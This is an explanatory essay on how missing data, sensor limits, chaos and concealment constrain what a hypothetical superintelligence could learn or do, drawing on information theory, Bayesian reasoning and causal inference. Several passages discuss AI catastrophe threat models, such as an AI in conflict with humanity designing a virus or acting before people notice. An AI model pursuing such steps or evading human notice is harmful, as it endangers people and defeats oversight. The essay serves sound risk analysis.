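# How missing data and limited observation constrain what a superintelligence could achieve

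## The claim that intelligence cannot replace information

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still bound by physical law. Some researchers fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. One reply is that an agent can reason only from what it has observed, and that greater intelligence does not make up for missing observations. People who study these dangers describe them in threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The reply applies to any step that requires the AI to know something, such as which changes would make a virus spread or where a navy keeps its submarines.

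The opposite idea, that enough intelligence would make everything knowable, is much older than computers. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything that exists at a single instant, and can analyse all of it. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet's path, and forecast its closest approach to the sun to within about a month. Laplace held that a single molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

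Laplace's imagined intelligence has both unlimited reasoning and complete data, and a superintelligence would have only the first, even on a very generous definition. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) grants its imagined system arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by physical law. Any limit on such a system also applies to weaker ones. But the definition doesn't include knowledge of every molecule's position. Clairaut likewise could not have begun his calculation without Halley's three old sightings. Laplace thought humans would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, and offered probability as the tool for reasoners with incomplete knowledge.

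### Bits and Bayesian updating

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Finding a key hidden in one of eight drawers takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers that each rule out half the remaining drawers leave only one. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million.

Evidence is seldom conclusive, and Bayesian updating is the rule for changing a probability in light of imperfect evidence. Laplace worked on an early form of it in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781), reasoning from events back to their causes. Suppose that one in a hundred pumps of a certain make has a cracked seal, and that a warning light comes on in 90 percent of the cracked pumps but also in 10 percent of the sound ones. If a mechanic sees the light come on, the probability of a crack rises from 1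 percent to about 8 percent.

Out of a thousand pumps, ten have a crack, and a warning light comes on for nine of them. It also comes on for 99 of the 990 sound pumps, so nine of the 108 lit pumps have a crack, or about 8 percent. The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a crack were 1 to 99 before the light came on. The light is nine times as likely to come on for a cracked pump as for a sound one, so the odds rise to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A second warning from an independent sensor with the same error rates would raise them to 9 to 11 (45 percent), and a third to 81 to 11 (88 percent). An observation that doubles the odds provides one bit of evidence, so each of these warnings provides a little over three bits.

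How far the light shifts the odds depends on that ratio of nine. If the light came on equally often in sound and cracked pumps, the ratio would be one, and even a million lights would leave the odds at 1 to 99. Studying the same light for longer does not help either, since it does not produce a new reading.

Many people who meet a problem like this answer "90 percent" because they forget how rare cracks are. Their mistake is a limit of a method, a failure that better reasoning or a better algorithm could remove using the same data. Given one light and those error rates, the correct answer is one in twelve, for the mechanic and for a superintelligence alike. The doubt that remains is a limit on any method, a failure that no reasoner could avoid with the same data. A superintelligence could still get more data by opening the pump.

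*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) turns the claim into a formula. It defines an "Observability Gap" as

gap = 1 − (bits that the observations carry about the causes) ÷ (bits needed to know the causes fully).

Someone who learns only that the key is in one of the top four of eight drawers has one of the three bits needed to locate it, a gap of two thirds. The paper concludes that when the gap is large, no amount of sophisticated reasoning can compensate. This is surely right about the missing bits themselves, but the formula counts every bit equally, and a decision may need only some of them. For example, a burglar who can carry off all four top drawers does not need the other two bits.

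### Four obstacles

What stands between an agent and the information it wants takes several forms, and they call for different remedies.

Missing data is the simplest case, because nobody made the observation. A shopkeeper who asks customers what they think of the shop hears nothing from people who walked past, however many customers she asks. This problem is central to the doubts about superintelligence that the econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, more than 40 percent of the answers about income are missing. A bigger survey with the same response rate would be missing the same share. Only a different kind of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer can narrow the range of possible estimates. Dominitz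 and Manski see no indication that the dominant machine-learning approach will do better than humans at finding credible assumptions.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

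An agent can often fill in missing data by running an experiment, but experiments take time. A gardener who wants to know whether a new rose survives frost has to wait for winter. Experiments on cells and animals also have to wait for biological processes, as Amodei notes, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. A project can therefore have a minimum duration that extra intelligence does not shorten.

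Sensor limits arise when someone made the observation, but the instrument was too coarse or the background too strong. Suppose a security camera films a car at the far end of a street, and the number plate covers only a few grey pixels. Software can sharpen the picture to show a plausible plate, but if several plates would have produced the same pixels, it can't determine from the picture which one was there. A better camera, or many frames from slightly different positions, would provide the missing detail.

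In mathematics, chaos is the rapid growth of small uncertainties, which makes even a good measurement today of little use for predicting the system's state much later. Heninger and Johnson base their case for limits on superintelligence mainly on this. A coin toss illustrates the problem, although it is simpler than the systems mathematicians usually call chaotic. A difference in the thumb's push too small to feel changes which face lands up. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI is unlikely to predict coin flips any time soon, because a prediction would need near-perfect calculation over an impossibly large number of variables. Better measurement helps with a coin toss, but in a truly chaotic system each improvement extends the forecast only a little.

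Concealment differs from other causes of missing information because someone is working against the observer. A card player hides their cards and may also bluff, so even the visible evidence can mislead. An essay in Lawfare describes a more serious case from 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that before. It was not stupid to reason from past behaviour, but the conclusion was wrong, and the analysts' error was corrected by photographs taken from an aircraft.

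Real problems combine these obstacles. A hostile submarine commander hides by keeping the boat quiet, which creates a sensor problem for the other side. A biologist may lack data because the relevant experiment takes ten years. Distinguishing the obstacles is still useful because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For instance, more computing power may help find a faint pattern in a noisy recording, but it doesn't help if nobody made the recording.

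### Low ceilings and ample headroom

Whether a limit matters in practice depends on how close humans already are to it. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave a superintelligence little room to outdo people. Some tasks are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. Others have a "low ceiling" because they are so hard that even a perfect reasoner does little better than a human. One example is predicting a fair coin toss, where the ceiling is 50 percent accuracy.

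Chess leaves a lot of room for greater intelligence to improve results without any additional information. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives ratings of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Taken at face value, the 706-point gap means that Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. Both sides see the whole board, so the gap comes entirely from choosing better moves. Before computers became strong at chess, nobody could have said how much better the moves could get.

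Most tasks that matter fall between the pure chance of a coin toss and the complete information of chess. Poker does too. No player, however intelligent, can know the next card from a fair shuffle, but strong players still win money from weak ones over a long evening because they judge the odds better and bet accordingly. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as substantially uncertain fields that still reward skill, since the best moves reliably raise the chance of success. There can therefore be much room to improve at the contest as a whole, even when the next event is hard to predict.

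People can also easily mistake the limits of a method for a low limit on what any method could achieve. There are proofs that some chaotic systems can be predicted only to a limited degree. For forecasting an election or changing someone's mind, the main evidence for a limit is that nobody has done much better so far, which would also be true if people were just not very good at the task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many practical tasks involve so much irreducible uncertainty that even highly capable AI may not substantially outperform human experts. A 2026 response to them, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, contends that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

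### What the two sides dispute

Sceptics argue that catastrophic scenarios credit AI with knowledge it could not have. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts that more computing power brings large gains in well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess. But he argues that in societies, markets and ecosystems, extra reasoning brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out first. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, since nobody has minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances. Heylighen concludes that computation alone is unlikely to confer the "near-omniscient power" that the scenarios assume.

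Some writing about superintelligence invites the charge that it assumes omniscience. In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal later set out to test this claim, which is about learning a great deal from little data, not about knowing everything. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are also aware of the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists it among the questions the book takes up.

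The main reply to the sceptical argument is that an AI in conflict with humanity would only need to know more and act better than its opponents, who also rely on instruments to observe the world and cannot predict next month's weather either. Sotala points out that the existence of limits on prediction does not imply that humans are close to them. Some add that an agent can often steer events without predicting them, and that the sceptical argument, applied consistently, would rule out much that humans have already achieved.

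Amodei takes a position between the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Borrowing from economics, Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. More thinking helps a laboratory little while it waits for cells to grow, just as more pilots help an air force little if it has no spare planes. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing faster experiments or building instruments to collect the missing data.

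Asking whether intelligence can replace missing information is better than asking whether a superintelligence would be omniscient, because the question can be applied to each step in a threat model. Some steps require only an advantage over other people. An AI trying to win an argument or outbid a rival firm has to beat only its competitors, and it benefits from what they don't know. Other steps require meeting a physical standard, regardless of how the AI compares with people. A new virus may fail to spread from person to person even if its designer understood biology far better than any human does. If the data needed to get the design right do not exist, the designer has to obtain them, which may take time, laboratories and the help of people who could notice what is going on.

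## How much can be learned from a small amount of data

Claude Shannon developed information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, in 1948. It sets exact limits on what can be learned from a dataset. These limits apply to every reasoner, because the proofs don't depend on how the reasoner works. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence and data is over how far people's best results fall short of these limits.

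### What computation cannot add

The central quantity is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write V for an unknown fact about the world, Y for the data, and G for the guess that a reasoner computes from the data. If the data are the reasoner's only link to the fact, then

I(V; G) ≤ I(V; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the data processing inequality. The guess cannot contain more information about the fact than the data did, whatever computation lies between them. If a clerk weighs parcels and writes down only the nearest kilogram, no later analysis of the ledger will recover the grams.

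The inequality applies to the ledger alone only if there is no other source of information about a parcel's weight. Someone who knows that a parcel holds four standard bricks has another source, so the inequality then applies to the ledger and the knowledge of bricks taken together. The limit also depends on what the data contain, which may be much more than anyone has extracted from them. The number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, but most people would have to work to find 89 and 97. The calculation adds no information in Shannon's sense, but they still learn something new from it.

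### How many readings it takes

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy link can carry information reliably. MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem* gives it as

C = B · log2(1 + S/N) bits per second,

where B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the link passes, measured in hertz. S and N stand for the mean power of the signal and of the noise, so S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. At any rate below C, a good enough code makes errors as rare as the sender wants. Above C, no code can.

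*The Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1966) describes Shannon's model, in which a link of bandwidth B passes 2B separate numbers a second. Each number carries at most ½ · log2(1 + S/N) bits. The same limit applies to a scientific instrument with Gaussian noise, where the quantity being measured takes the place of the transmitted signal. Real readings usually carry less, because natural signals are not efficiently encoded.

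Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01, meaning the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal. A typical fluctuation is then ten times as large as the effect under study, and one reading carries at most ½ · log2(1.01), or about 0.007 bits. A scientist choosing among 1,024 equally likely hypotheses needs ten bits. If the noise in each reading is independent, the total information is at most the sum of the information in each, so the scientist needs at least about 1,400 readings to be sure of the answer.

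With fewer readings the scientist can still guess, and Fano's inequality limits how good the guess can be. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give this form for equally likely hypotheses:

error rate ≥ 1 − (bits in the data + 1) ÷ log2(number of hypotheses).

The extra 1 accounts for uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is at most one bit. Five hundred readings provide at most 3.6 bits. Adding one and dividing by ten gives 0.46, so any reasoner, however intelligent, will choose wrongly at least 54 percent of the time.

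That is a high error rate, but a blind guess would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The minimum error rate also falls quickly when a rough answer is enough. Suppose the 1,024 hypotheses come in 32 families of 32, and the scientist needs only the right family. The answer then takes five bits instead of ten, and Scarlett and Cevher's version of the formula for approximate answers gives a minimum error rate of only 8 percent for the same 500 readings. And 1,400 readings is not always a large number. A microphone recording at CD quality takes 44,100 samples a second, although neighbouring samples often share the same noise.

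An intelligent observer can also learn more from each observation by choosing what to observe. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples, exactly one of them infected, and a test that works on mixtures. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. The first result provides only about a hundredth of a bit of information, because it is almost certain to be negative. If the laboratory instead tests a mixture of half the samples, then repeats this with whichever half must contain the infected one, it finds that sample in ten tests. No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results, because identifying one sample among 1,024 requires ten bits and a yes-or-no result provides at most one.

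### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data is in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit a second. After about a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived, and they seem to form a picture. After ten years of work, physicists have two leading theories. One treats the picture as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as the output of a simple computer program. The first 128 bits of a second picture are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. Over the following decades, people work out much of the physics of the senders' world.

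Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. Critics of his webcam and apple example sometimes omit his qualification that, after three frames, general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) might not be the leading hypothesis. He also accepts the limits from information theory. A reasoner cannot expect one more bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to a quantity carries no information about it. But he objects that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be a low one. He compares this to a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for fireproof clothing to help.

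The story is weak evidence because its author decided what the pictures would show. Even in the story, ten years of brilliant analysis cannot rule out either of two theories until new data arrive.

titotal, a computational physicist, takes the passage to mean that the frames would give a superintelligence good reason to believe in Newton's or Einstein's gravity, and argues that they would not. A webcam can show that an apple speeds up as it falls, but not why. In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, yet two apples that fall side by side go straight down and not towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds the pull would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently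 because of a missed division by the apple's mass, but the argument does not depend on it.)

To infer Newton's law of gravity from frames of a falling apple, the machine would have to suppose an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations fit the frames just as well, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything or the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship. Physicists needed special equipment to get further. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls with a delicate balance, a 160-kilogram weight and a case to keep out the wind. Astronomers distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's using a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and the slight bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. More frames of the apple would soon add little, because the 21st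 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed.

titotal saves a trick for the end. The pictures of an apple and some grass that readers have been studying are computer graphics, and the software behind them contains neither theory of gravity. A machine that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

Some readers replied that the frames contain much more than a falling motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water droplets bend it. A photograph can take up megabytes, while the basic laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte of computer code. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from those.

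Others doubted that Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. Einstein's central equation is short, and a mind used to curved geometry might find it natural. The spaceship example slightly supports this view, because Einstein's route to the theory began with the thought that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration. But Einstein was trying to reconcile gravity with experimental results on light and electricity, and the apple frames include none of those results. Some defenders conceded that the three frames were an exaggeration but kept the broader claim that a good enough reasoner could extract far more from the same data than people do.

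### Listing a theory and having grounds for it

Part of this dispute goes away if we distinguish listing a hypothesis from having grounds to prefer it. Listing hypotheses takes no data. A program that printed every string of symbols in order of length would eventually print Einstein's equations. titotal similarly points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations for gravity without having deduced them.

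Data change the odds between two theories only when the data are more likely under one than under the other. In a video of a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by far less than a pixel, so every frame is equally likely under both theories, and no number of frames can shift the odds between them.

The starting odds depend on the reasoner's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the data. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives the shorter ones more weight. In the standard version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. A theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable and needs 20 bits of evidence to become equally probable.

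Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Twenty frames of a falling apple are equally consistent with the theory that it will keep falling and the theory that it will stop in mid-air at frame 21. Only a prior separates the two. A good prior also reduces the data needed. If one of the 1,024 hypotheses starts with a probability of one half and the others share the rest equally, the average amount left to learn drops from ten bits to six, and the minimum number of readings drops from about 1,400 to about 840. But if the favoured hypothesis is false, singling out the true one takes eleven bits, one more than if all had started equally likely.

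Solomonoff's prior assumes a choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. That choice matters less as data accumulate but could determine the result after three frames. The prior also favours worlds that follow short programs, and a full explanation of the frames has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law of gravity. Describing those objects takes far more than stating the law, so a clumsier law that needs less description of the objects might rank higher. Nobody can run the method, which Yudkowsky describes as requiring infinite computing power. A superintelligence bound by physical law would have to use an approximation.

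### Why the limit is often far away

titotal concedes that no real AI would be as starved of information as the one in the thought experiment. An AI that has read a physics textbook already knows general relativity. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the textbook is also data, which other people collected and condensed. Prior knowledge is the reason a doctor can sometimes name a disease after a ten-second look at a rash. The look only has to choose among the few dozen conditions that medicine has already described. By one estimate, forecasting the weather purely from past records would take 10^30 years of them, but forecasters who know the physics of air need nothing like that.

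Knowledge from one field is often useful in another. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces about sixty years before Einstein used it to describe gravity. *Limits to Learning*, an essay sceptical about superintelligence, plays down Einstein's individual genius by listing what he inherited, including this geometry, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light. The list also shows how much a reasoner can do with results that other people collected for other purposes.

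Scientists can also have data for decades before anyone finds the theory that explains them. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and nobody explained it satisfactorily until Einstein did in 1915. An AI that could work with the entire scientific literature at once might find more cases like this, though nobody knows how many there are. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a practical test for superintelligence modelled on insights such as relativity. A fair test of that kind would give the machine the evidence Einstein had, including Mercury's orbit, rather than a single observation such as a falling apple.

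### How much data people and models use

Current AI models seem to use data far less efficiently than they could. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people also learn from sight and touch and start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The models also pick up facts in more languages than any person could learn.

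Even so, the difference remains large. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes current AI as needing much more data than a human to learn a new skill, and as worse at applying what it has learned to new situations. Models learn better from examples in their current input than from scratch in training. Since people learn from so much less text, at least part of the models' need for data must come from the limits of their learning method.

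### Would a shortage of data hold AI back?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. One objection is that training takes data, and the supply of data can't grow that fast. Forethought replies that the explosion would consist of better software, which largely means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data. In this account, the AI would first invent a way of learning at least as efficient as a human's, and then learn each job from about as many examples as a person needs, rather than millions.

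Forethought still expects data problems to slow the explosion. Today's models are good at the standard techniques of AI research because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. An AI may be worse at using a technique it has just invented, because nobody has written about it yet. Good demonstrations will also become harder to get. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from, but once an AI surpasses the experts, it has to construct better examples itself. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It argues that they make every stage harder by roughly the same proportion, so if each stage would have been quicker than the last without them, it will still be quicker with them.

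The AI would then have to learn the other jobs in the economy. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share data that give them an advantage over rivals, but Forethought thinks many would accept a deal in which the resulting AI worked only for them. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

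The argument depends on a learning method that nobody has invented yet. The human brain shows that such data efficiency is possible, and learning methods often transfer well to new tasks even when trained systems do not. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same method, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. However, Forethought says it is unclear how much more data-efficient the training of language models has become, and that better data may account for a large fraction of the measured progress in software. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend partly assume that data quality will keep improving, which Forethought expects to become harder.

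*Limits to Learning* takes the opposite view, that data set the ceiling for any intelligence, natural or artificial. Part of its case rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of data, and researchers fit the other letters to experiments. Making the model bigger shrinks only the middle term. With a fixed amount of data, no increase in size will bring the error below E + B/D^b. The essay accepts that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days. But it could play against itself and so generate almost unlimited data, which is not possible for most real-world tasks.

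This argument relies on B and b, which describe only one way of learning. A better method would have different values, and the values for a child's way of learning would presumably be very different. Only E, the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, looks like a limit on any method. The scaling laws are good evidence that today's models perform worse when data are scarce, but we can't use them to predict how a more efficient learner would perform.

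The essay's historical argument is stronger because it does not depend on a particular algorithm. The Romans were no less intelligent than later Europeans, but they never came up with Hindu-Arabic numerals. On this view, new knowledge comes from many people trying things, most of which fail. The essay poses a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years, and many people would sensibly take the papers. Yet the essay does not conclude that AI is safe, since a large group of AI agents could accumulate experience together, as human cultures have.

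Forethought mostly discusses skills that people already have and can demonstrate, and a more efficient learner would need fewer examples to learn those. Discovering facts that nobody has observed is different. An AI can generate synthetic data for its own training, which may help it make better use of the data it has, but by the data processing inequality this adds no new information about the outside world. Synthetic data may be enough in mathematics, where the AI can check a proof without observing anything. But an AI may still need a laboratory to find out what an untested drug does to the liver, and some questions can't be settled by any amount of the same kind of data.

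## Causes and states that the data do not reveal

In econometrics, an identification problem is a question that no one can answer by collecting more data of the same kind. The shopkeeper who hears only from her own customers has this kind of problem. Dominitz and Manski use such problems to test the idea of superintelligence because they think essentially all data collected to guide decisions have gaps.

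### How far missing answers can move an average

Suppose everyone in a population has an outcome between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 can stand for yes, and the average is then the share of people who would say yes. If a share m of the people give no answer, the average for the whole population is

average = (1 − m) × (average among those who answered) + m × (average among those who did not).

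A large enough survey reveals everything on the right-hand side except the last average, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible result and setting it to 1 gives the highest. These differ by m, so the data alone can only narrow the overall average to an interval of width m.

In election polls this interval can be very wide. Suppose 2 percent of the voters called respond, and 55 percent of those respondents support a candidate. True support among all the voters called could then be anywhere from 1.1 percent, if none of the others support the candidate, to 99.1 percent, if all of them do. Calling ten times as many voters would bring in about ten times as many answers, but the interval would stay the same because 98 percent of those called would still not respond.

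*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4 percent. Among respondents who were not undecided, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The usual formula, which accounts only for random sampling error, gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the pollster assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, the best estimate becomes 50.1 percent, with a margin of error of 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents would not reduce that margin at the same response rate.

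Pollsters usually try to correct for non-response by weighting. If young people respond half as often as others, for example, each young respondent counts double. This corrects the imbalance between age groups, but the young people who respond may still differ from those who don't. Weighting does not narrow the interval without some knowledge of the people who didn't respond.

Assumptions about non-respondents narrow this range. If between 30 and 70 percent of them supported Trump, the margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. Assuming instead that they were up to ten points less favourable to Trump than respondents, and no more favourable, turns the clear lead among respondents into a near tie, with his estimated support at 49.5 percent, give or take 5.1.

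Nobody seriously expected a result of 1 percent or 99 percent, and polls with tiny response rates often come within a few points of the outcome. Pollsters can trust them to that extent because they also have past election results, which include the votes of people who would never talk to a pollster and show how far earlier polls missed. Dominitz and Manski accept that such evidence can help, but its value depends on whether the next election resembles the previous ones.

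The interval is also much less of a problem when few answers are missing. If 90 percent of voters respond and 70 percent of them support a candidate, true support is between 63 and 73 percent, so the pollster can name the leader without knowing how the other voters would answer. An agent can often act on a range, as long as every value in it supports the same decision.

### Outcomes that never happened

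Some data are missing because the event never took place. A medical record shows what happened to a patient who took a drug, but not the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient without it. Dominitz and Manski point out that the same bound applies to counterfactual outcomes. If half of all patients take a drug, the records only narrow the survival rate that would result from treating everyone to a range 50 percentage points wide. The range for treating nobody is equally wide.

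The drug's effect is the difference between those two rates, so its interval is 100 percentage points wide. The width does not depend on the share of patients who take the drug, because the records lack one outcome for every patient, either the one with the drug or the one without it. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. The records rule out half of that range, but the remaining half always includes zero. The records alone therefore cannot show whether the drug helps or harms on average, however many patients they cover.

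The table describes two imaginary worlds in which half of all patients take a drug.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the drug | a random half | the more robust half |
| Survival among patients who took it | 70% | 70% |
| Survival among patients who did not | 30% | 30% |
| Survival if everyone took it | 70% | 40% |
| Survival if nobody took it | 30% | 60% |
| Average effect of the drug | +40 points | −20 points |

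In World B, 70 percent of the robust patients survive with the drug, but 90 percent would have survived without it. Of the frail patients, 30 percent survive without the drug, and 10 percent would have survived with it. The drug harms both groups, but it looks beneficial because the people who take it were already healthier. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here robustness, influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If the records do not mention robustness, a doctor in World A and a doctor in World B have the same data.

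Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a subtler example. A quarter of their imaginary patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug raises survival in this group from 70 to 100 percent. In everyone else it lowers survival from 30 percent to zero. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all happen to be resistant. The records show 74 percent survival with the drug and 32 percent without it. If a health official relied on those figures and ordered the drug for everyone, survival would be 25 percent, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. The official could not have learned from the two survival rates that doctors were mostly choosing patients whom the drug helped.

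### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into a hierarchy of three levels. The first, seeing, concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second, doing, concerns the results of actions, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, imagining, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

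Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost any system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. A system picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some action. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums this up as correlation never implying causation without assumptions. Like the data processing inequality, the theorem applies however the reasoner works, so more computing does not help.

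Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as ruling out learning about causes by observation. Much of their field studies which modest assumptions are enough to infer effects from observations. One of their examples is equivalent to three lamps in a row. A lamp at one end switches on and off at random, and each of the others copies the lamp before it, with a 10 percent chance of error. Still photographs can't show whether the signal runs from left to right or from right to left, because both directions produce the same patterns with the same frequencies. The direction matters to anyone who wants to control the lamps. If someone forces the left lamp on, the right lamp will be on 82 percent of the time if the signal runs rightwards, but will stay at 50 percent if it runs leftwards. A film that showed which lamp changes first would reveal the direction without anyone touching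 a switch, assuming that causes come before their effects.

Research on smoking and lung cancer is a famous case of the same kind. Nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, and some scientists suspected that a hidden trait caused both smoking and cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking itself was harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody could name a plausible candidate. Their argument is consistent with the theorem because it assumes that such a powerful trait would have been noticed. It still shows that good reasoning can reach a convincing answer from data that do not formally settle the question.

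### What a randomised experiment adds

In a randomised experiment, chance, such as a coin toss, decides who gets the treatment. The treated and untreated groups then have about the same mix of robust and frail people, and of any other traits that nobody thought to measure. Each group therefore shows what would have happened to the other. A large trial in World A would find survival of 70 percent with the drug and 30 percent without it, while one in World B would find 40 percent with it and 60 percent without it. A trial can therefore settle a question that the records could not, but someone has to run it.

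Even a perfect trial leaves some questions open. Suppose half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would certainly have lived without it in the second. A bigger trial would not show which explanation is right because, as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) notes, nobody can rerun the experiment on people who took the drug to see how they would have done without it.

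This matters little to a government that has to choose one treatment for everyone, since it needs only the average, but it matters a great deal to a doctor treating one patient. If a blood test could distinguish the people the drug saves from those it kills, a trial that recorded the test results would reveal the difference. The trial supplies the data, but somebody first has to guess which test to include, and a better reasoner would probably guess better.

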